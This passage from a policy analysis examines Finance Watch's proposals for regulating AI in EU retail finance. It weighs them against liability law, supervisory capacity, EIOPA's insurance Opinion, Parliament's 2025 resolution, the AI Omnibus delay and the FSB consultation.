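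Norwood is therefore right that the EU has no harmonised liability rules designed for AI, though other laws give claimants some help. A person who suffers loss from a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation, and the firm must show that it was not responsible for the breach. An inaccurate payment record could well be such a breach. In cases of ethnic or sex discrimination, EU law already shifts the burden of proof to the firm once the claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination. These laws don't help a person harmed by a model that complies with both sets of rules but is bad at predicting who will repay.

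The main objection to a reversed burden of proof is that it would expose lenders to too many weak claims. A bank that refuses thousands of people a month could face demands from any of them to prove itself innocent, and might settle small claims to avoid legal costs. Other borrowers would bear some of that cost. Critics of the withdrawn directive complained more broadly that too much regulation hurts European competitiveness, which another report by Euronews (2025) gives as a possible reason for the withdrawal. Kai Zenner, who works for Axel Voss, the member of Parliament in charge of the file, disagrees in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* (2025). He argues that people would buy more European AI if they trusted it and had a clear route to redress, but neither he nor the critics offer figures.

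The cost would depend a lot on the lender's model. Lenders must already document their assessment procedures and the information they use. A bank with a readable model could use the applicant's file to show how the missed payment affected her score. A bank with an opaque model would find it much harder to prove that a fault had not affected the score. Probably the best argument for reversing the burden of proof is that it would give lenders a financial reason to choose readable models without banning the others. The rule would be easier to defend if it applied only after the claimant had shown some sign of an error, which would filter out people who are merely disappointed.

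Lawmakers would also have to decide who pays when the bank bought its model from another company. According to *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, the March 2025 report proposes holding "providers of AI-powered services" liable, a phrase that could mean the bank, the software company or both. A legal report from Banque de France (2025) states that financial institutions bear full liability towards their clients, while the liability of their AI suppliers is negotiated by contract. That helps the applicant, who can sue the bank she dealt with, but the bank may struggle to recover the money if its supplier is much larger and sets the terms.

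### Supervisors' staff and tools

Reviews and lawsuits rely on customers to complain, and most rejected applicants don't know whether the model was faulty. A supervisor can compare thousands of files and find patterns, such as discrimination, that no single applicant could see.

According to the March 2025 report, supervisors have difficulty keeping up with firms' use of AI and fulfilling their mandates. That is plausible, but Finance Watch doesn't appear to have said how large the shortfall is. The report's published summary, Norwood's slides and the response to the Financial Stability Board contain no figures for staff or budgets.

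Supervisors largely agree with the complaint. Beau (2025) chairs the ACPR, the French authority for banks and insurers. In *Implementing effective surveillance of AI in the financial sector*, he writes that financial rules already apply to AI algorithms, but that in practice these are "currently not subject to very comprehensive oversight". The ACPR expects to enforce the AI Act's high-risk rules in French finance and has set up a task force to prepare. It has long experience of checking models, but assessing explainability and fairness is new to it. Beau thinks it will probably need outside help, from a shared pool of state experts, research institutes and perhaps private compliance firms. Private firms could have conflicts of interest if they also work for banks.

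The ACPR has some tools of its own. One, LUCIA, analyses large volumes of bank transactions so that inspectors can test a bank's models for detecting money laundering. In February 2024 the authority held an event at which data scientists and supervisors used language models to build prototypes, including some that summarised reports and pre-checked documents for compliance. The ECB has a similar system, Athena, for searching and analysing supervisory documents. These tools save staff time, but only a tool like LUCIA lets inspectors test a bank's models, and LUCIA was built for money-laundering models, not credit models.

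Financial firms worldwide are adopting AI at more than twice the rate of regulators, according to a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance study covered by PYMNTS (2026). This comparison is a poor measure of supervision. To find out whether a lender discriminates, an authority needs the lender's data, the power to demand them and a few people who know how to analyse them, rather than AI tools of its own. Beau reasonably argues that supervisors who use AI will understand it better, but the number of data scientists on inspection teams would be a more informative figure.

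EU law is just as vague about resources. The Consumer Credit Directive's preamble calls for authorities to have "adequate resources" without saying what is adequate. The AI Act goes a little further by requiring governments to report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' money and staff. Finance Watch could use those reports to turn its complaint into a specific demand.

### Dependence on a few AI providers

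The March 2025 report also warns that financial firms rely on unregulated outside AI providers, and that a handful of dominant companies control critical models and infrastructure. A survey by the French markets authority, AMF (2026), similarly found that firms mainly buy ready-made tools and depend heavily on a small number of non-European suppliers. The firms named technological dependence and a lack of internal skills among the risks. Customer-facing uses were still a minority, though growing.

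If one of these suppliers has an outage, many banks may lose the same service at once. If several banks use the same flawed scoring model, an applicant refused by one will probably be refused by the others. Supervisors have trouble seeing how much banks rely on the same suppliers. A Financial Stability Board report, covered in Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), found that authorities were at an "early stage" of monitoring AI risks and listed dependence on third parties among the hardest to track, partly because data are scarce.

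"Unregulated" is too strong for some of the suppliers, however. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets the ESAs oversee technology companies that are critical to finance. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It didn't include OpenAI or Anthropic, though banks can often reach such companies' models through a cloud provider on the list. The law deals with outages, security and similar risks, but doesn't require anyone to check whether a supplier's model treats borrowers fairly.

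### The regulatory gap analysis

Finally, the March 2025 report calls for a regulatory gap analysis to ensure that the law adequately covers every financial activity that uses AI. Norwood's complaints about the AI Act, the GDPR, the sectoral laws and liability amount to a short version of such an analysis.

An OECD paper, by contrast, found that existing financial rules generally still apply to AI and that gaps are not the primary concern, according to the consultancy iason's summary in *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills*. The harder problem is for supervisors to apply general rules to complex and opaque systems. Beau similarly reports that early comparisons by the ESAs suggest the principles in EU sectoral law closely resemble the AI Act's requirements. A contributor to Eurofi concludes that the priority should be to implement and monitor existing rules.

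These findings mostly concern firms' duties, such as managing risks and keeping records. Gaps are easier to find in customers' rights. A person refused a consumer loan can now demand an explanation and a human review, while a person refused a mortgage or a car insurance claim has to rely on the GDPR or national law. None of them can rely on an EU liability rule written for AI. Reviewing what customers of each retail service can do after a bad decision would be fairly quick, and more useful than another comparison of risk management duties.

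## The consultations and what EU institutions did

Finance Watch called for its gap analysis in March 2025, nine months after the Commission started asking the financial sector about AI. Since then, EIOPA has issued guidance, the European Parliament has passed a resolution and lawmakers have amended the AI Act. Some of the results resemble what Finance Watch wanted, but that alone is weak evidence of its influence, because supervisors and other consumer groups hold similar views and some of the texts are older than Finance Watch's reports. A draft that moved towards Finance Watch's position after Finance Watch commented on it would be much better evidence.

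### The Commission's 2024 consultation

The European Commission held a targeted consultation, a questionnaire for parties with a stake or expertise in a subject, from 18 June to 13 September 2024. It also planned workshops for the autumn, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission targeted consultation on AI in finance* (2024). The Commission's *Targeted consultation on artificial intelligence in the financial sector* (2024) has three parts. The first covers the general use of AI, including its benefits, risks and access to data. The second covers particular uses in banking, market infrastructure, securities, insurance and asset management, and the third covers the AI Act.

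Consumer associations could reply, but the Commission particularly welcomed the views of firms that provide or use AI, and it wrote most of the questions for them. It asked whether respondents used AI, whether AI had changed their business model and who developed their systems. Consumer groups could say little in answer to these questions, but they could score explainability, bias and unclear liability as problems on a scale of one to ten, and rank consumer protection among eight kinds of risk.

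The part on the AI Act had the same slant. The Commission asked which functions should fall outside the two high-risk uses, and why, but not which other uses should be added. It also asked whether any financial law might impede AI. Its example was a rule against risk models that nobody can fully explain, which is roughly the kind of rule Finance Watch wants.

The Commission said it did not aim to create "new duplicative requirements" or ones that could stifle innovation. This did not rule out all of Finance Watch's later proposals, since a ban on price optimisation in all consumer sales would hardly duplicate existing requirements, but a respondent would have had to raise them unprompted. Finance Watch does not appear to have published a reply. The Commission promised a report on the findings only "depending on the progress made".

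Replies from other organisations on the two sides were far apart. AFME (2024), the banks' lobby group, argued that many of the risks are familiar from other technology and that its members already have mature systems for managing them. BETTER FINANCE (2024), which represents individual investors and is separate from Finance Watch, wanted more clarity about uses outside the high-risk category. MLex reported that by July 2025 the Commission was preparing guidelines on applying the AI Act in finance. Guidelines explain existing law, which fits the consultation's stated aim.

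### EIOPA's Opinion on AI in insurance

EIOPA dealt with the insurance uses that the AI Act doesn't class as high-risk, such as car insurance pricing and claims handling. It published a draft Opinion on 11 February 2025 (EIOPA, 2025) and took comments until 12 May, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA launches public consultation on AI governance and risk management* (2025). Finance Watch's first report came out on 5 March, too late to shape the draft, and its second in July, after comments had closed. Finance Watch doesn't appear to have published a comment on the draft.

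In the final Opinion of 6 August 2025, EIOPA expects insurers to be able to explain the outcomes of their AI systems "meaningfully". It suggests several ways to do so:

- use a readable model instead of a black box;
- use the complex model only to challenge and refine a traditional one, for example by letting it find a pattern that the insurer then adds to its ordinary pricing formula;
- apply a method such as SHAP or LIME, and document its assumptions and limits.

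Supervisors and auditors should get a comprehensive account of how the system works. Customers should get a simple explanation of how the system influenced a decision that matters to them, but only if they ask. Other safeguards can make up for an opaque system only if the insurer has no suitable alternative.

EIOPA treats human oversight mainly as a question of who does what inside the company. Board members are responsible for the use of AI and need to know enough about it. Compliance and audit staff check that the systems comply with the law, actuaries control the systems in their own field, and the data protection officer checks the use of personal data. Insurers should train the relevant staff. These arrangements don't give customers the right Norwood proposes, to have a person reconsider a rejected claim. EIOPA wants customers to have redress, and thinks insurers' existing complaints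 procedures would normally be enough.

The Opinion does not bind insurers. EIOPA addressed it to national supervisors and wrote that it sets no new requirements. Supervisors don't have to follow it or explain why they don't, as they must with EIOPA's guidelines. But the insurance laws it interprets are binding, and EIOPA's *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) points out that insurers must comply with the framework their national supervisor applies. A supervisor that adopts EIOPA's reading could treat an insurer's failure to explain its pricing model as a breach of Solvency II's governance rules and act against the insurer. In August 2027, two years after publishing the Opinion, EIOPA plans to look at what supervisors have done.

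Insurance Europe (2025) had warned that supervisors' expectations might become binding obligations in practice. EIOPA replied that "should" doesn't imply an obligation, according to DLA Piper's *AI and insurance* (2025). It also added a reference to the Commission's guidelines on what counts as AI, gave examples of how to judge a system's impact, and made clear that it would expect little for low-risk systems. BETTER FINANCE (2025) had supported the draft and asked for a risk assessment of every AI system in insurance. Most of the changes addressed concerns about cost and legal uncertainty, so the industry probably had more effect on the final text than consumer groups did. But EIOPA still issued guidance on these uses, although Insurance Europe had told the Commission in 2024 that it wouldn't help.

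EIOPA writes in its Opinion that AI systems were "either non-existent or not widely used" when lawmakers approved the insurance laws. Norwood makes the same claim about financial laws, in nearly the same words, in Finance Watch slides from seven months later, and may well have borrowed the phrase from EIOPA.

### Banking and investment services

The EBA compared the AI Act with EU banking and payments law and published its conclusions in November 2025. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. These findings are useful to banks that have to comply with both sets of rules, but they don't settle whether customers have enough rights, for example when a mortgage applicant can't get a human review.

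ESMA's main contribution on retail customers was a May 2024 statement reminding investment firms that MiFID II, including the duty to act in the client's best interests, applies when they use AI. Finance Watch would agree, but it did not publish its first report on AI until ten months later.

### Parliament's resolution

Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in finance on 25 November 2025, by 426 votes to 182 with 39 abstentions. The resolution has no legal force, and the Commission doesn't have to propose anything in response.

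Finance Watch did contribute to the European Parliament's *Report on the impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector* (2025). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, was the rapporteur, who drafts the text and steers it through Parliament. An annex lists Finance Watch among 39 organisations whose input Kokalari included in the report. Twenty-seven of the other 38 are financial firms or their associations, such as Deutsche Bank, BlackRock and Insurance Europe. Six are public authorities, three are technology companies (OpenAI, Mistral AI and Salesforce), and the other two are a Swedish finance union and the Alan Turing Institute. BEUC and BETTER FINANCE aren't on the list.

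The list is good evidence that Finance Watch was heard, but Kokalari doesn't seem to have been persuaded. In an explanatory statement, the rapporteur argues that finance is already heavily regulated and that most uses of AI are low-risk with a human expert involved. The rapporteur adds that new laws made "out of fear of the unknown effects" would deprive the sector of AI's benefits and "should be off the table".

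Four paragraphs of the European Parliament's *Impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector* (2025) are close to subjects that Finance Watch has raised.

| Paragraph | Finance Watch's position | Parliament's position |
|---|---|---|
| 5, supervisors | They struggle to keep up with firms' use of AI | They lack AI expertise and tools, but shouldn't discourage innovation with overly prescriptive rules |
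| 11, gaps in the law | The EU needs a gap analysis | The EU should keep monitoring gaps, especially to protect consumers' rights and privacy |
| 20, new laws | The EU needs wider high-risk duties, data rules and a liability regime | Sectoral law is "mainly sufficient" and more of it would add complexity |
| 21, priorities | Black boxes undermine accountability throughout finance | Supervisors should put tangible risks before "abstract or theoretical concerns", while also addressing opacity and loss of accountability |

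Parliament agrees with Finance Watch about supervisors, but so do supervisors such as Beau, whose authority is also on Kokalari's list. Paragraph 11 first stresses how many rules already apply to finance, then calls for attention to gaps that affect consumers. This reads like a compromise, perhaps with the Social Democrats, who supported the report in committee while the Greens, the Left and two far-right groups opposed it. Finance Watch may have helped to get the point about gaps included, but its presence on the list doesn't show that.

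The disagreement is much clearer in paragraph 20, where Parliament notes that the Commission can assess the list of high-risk uses but doesn't ask it to add any. Parliament leaves room for new rules only if future developments in AI create gaps with substantial risks to consumers or financial stability. The resolution doesn't propose a liability regime either, although the Commission had formally withdrawn the AI Liability Directive the month before.

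Paragraph 21 exposes a weakness in Finance Watch's case. The group's argument that finance relies on causes while AI relies on correlations is abstract, and Norwood's slides contain no estimate of how many people opaque models have harmed. A count of wrongly refused loans or insurance claims would be harder for Parliament to dismiss. Supervisors would probably have to collect these figures, since rejected applicants can't.

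### The delay to the high-risk rules

Parliament's resolution refers to the Digital Omnibus as "upcoming", although the Commission had published it six days earlier, on 19 November 2025. The Omnibus was a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. One part, the AI Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. Another part would change the GDPR.

In July 2025, Finance Watch asked the EU not to delay the AI Act. The Commission later proposed a delay. *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025) reports that Norwood called this a "deregulate to accelerate" strategy at consumers' expense. Norwood warned that a biased model could lead a lender to refuse someone a loan, or that an insurer could charge a customer more because of their predicted health, "all without their knowledge or consent".

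The warning is partly right. Until the high-risk duties apply, the AI Act doesn't require a bank to check its scoring model's training data for bias or to design the model for human oversight. But "without their knowledge" goes too far for ordinary consumer loans. Where the revised Consumer Credit Directive is in force, a lender must tell rejected applicants if it used automated processing. EU anti-discrimination law and the GDPR also continued to apply during the delay.

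The Commission blamed slow preparation by member states and said that companies needed more time. It had a point, since many governments had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act, according to Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents companies that test products for compliance. The technical standards weren't ready either, so a small lender would have had to guess how much testing for bias was enough. The Commission proposed to link the new deadline to the availability of standards and similar support, as Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes* explains. The law firm also mentions intense lobbying for a delay. The Commission could have postponed only the duties that depended on standards, and not those such as keeping logs, which a bank can do without a European standard.

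Other consumer groups opposed the delay. BEUC's *Next steps AI Omnibus* (2026) also objected to a longer grace period for systems already on the market. Under the original Act, a high-risk system put into service before August 2026 would have to comply only if its design later changed significantly. The Commission proposed to move that cut-off along with the deadline. A bank could then introduce a scoring model in November 2027 and avoid the high-risk duties for as long as it used the model without significantly changing its design, which could matter more to some borrowers than the delay itself.

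Parliament approved the AI Omnibus on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted it on 29 June. According to BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), the duties for uses such as credit scoring and insurance now apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The list of high-risk uses is unchanged and still includes creditworthiness assessments and the pricing of life and health insurance. Finance Watch had wanted a longer list, so it did not get the timing or the scope it wanted.

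In November 2025, the Commission named December 2027 as the new date. AFME asked in 2026 for a delay until then and got it, but because its request came later, it would be just as hasty to credit the banks with the date.

The delay also leaves a gap in the rules for insurance. EIOPA left high-risk systems out of its Opinion to avoid overlapping with the AI Act. Supervisors therefore have EIOPA's guidance on AI that prices car insurance, but they have neither that guidance nor, until December 2027, the Act's duties for AI that prices life and health insurance, which lawmakers considered more dangerous. General insurance law covers both. EIOPA could fill the gap by telling supervisors to apply the Opinion's principles to life and health insurance in the meantime.

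### The data protection proposal

The change to the GDPR was still going through the legislature when the AI Omnibus passed in June 2026. Under the GDPR, a firm needs a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one, and a "legitimate interest" is another, provided the person's interests and rights don't outweigh it. The Commission wants the change to confirm that firms can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI.

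Norwood's slides describe the result as personal data being "freely processed" to train AI models without consent. The part about consent is correct, and BEUC makes the same objection, adding that people would find it harder to learn how firms use their data. "Freely" is wrong, because a firm would still have to weigh its interest against the customer's, and the Commission's proposal includes an unconditional right to object.

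The change may also be smaller than it sounds, because the EU's data protection authorities had already accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interest can justify training an AI model in some cases. A bank that wants to train a scoring model on its customers' past payments could try that argument today. Writing it into law would make the bank's legal position safer and leave it to customers to notice and object. Norwood's proposal to specify in financial law which data firms may use for training would limit the bank whichever legal basis it chose.

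### The response to the Financial Stability Board

While the AI Omnibus was passing into law, Finance Watch made its case to the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB published draft practices for firms that adopt AI on 10 June 2026 and took comments until 22 July (FSB, 2026). RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* lists 12 practices: four on governance, six on managing risk as firms develop and use AI, and two on cyber risk and outside suppliers.

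Finance Watch's *Response to Consultation* welcomes the practices but argues that voluntary adoption "will be insufficient" because AI is developing too quickly and the risks to customers and financial stability are too serious. Finance Watch wants the FSB and its members to agree on regulatory and supervisory standards, which each member would then write into its own law. It also offers its proposals for EU consumers as a model for international standards. The response is undated but must date from the six-week consultation.

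The FSB can't force its members to legislate, so Finance Watch was asking it to persuade them. There is a precedent in the standards for winding up failing banks, which the FSB agreed on after the financial crisis and the EU put into law in 2014. But governments had just spent enormous sums on rescuing banks, and AI has caused nothing comparable in finance. The speed of AI development also weakens the case for binding global standards somewhat, since they take years to agree on and may be out of date when they arrive.

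The FSB had published its final text by mid-October, when DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reported on it. The text still has 12 practices, which Hodge (2026) describes in *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'* as steps that institutions "should consider", so Finance Watch didn't get binding standards.

Finance Watch might have had a better chance of changing the practices themselves. The FSB asked eight questions, including whether the practices were clear and comprehensive enough and whether they could accommodate newer types of AI. Finance Watch answered only the first, on benefits and risks, and the last, which invited other comments, so it never told the FSB which of the 12 practices it would tighten.
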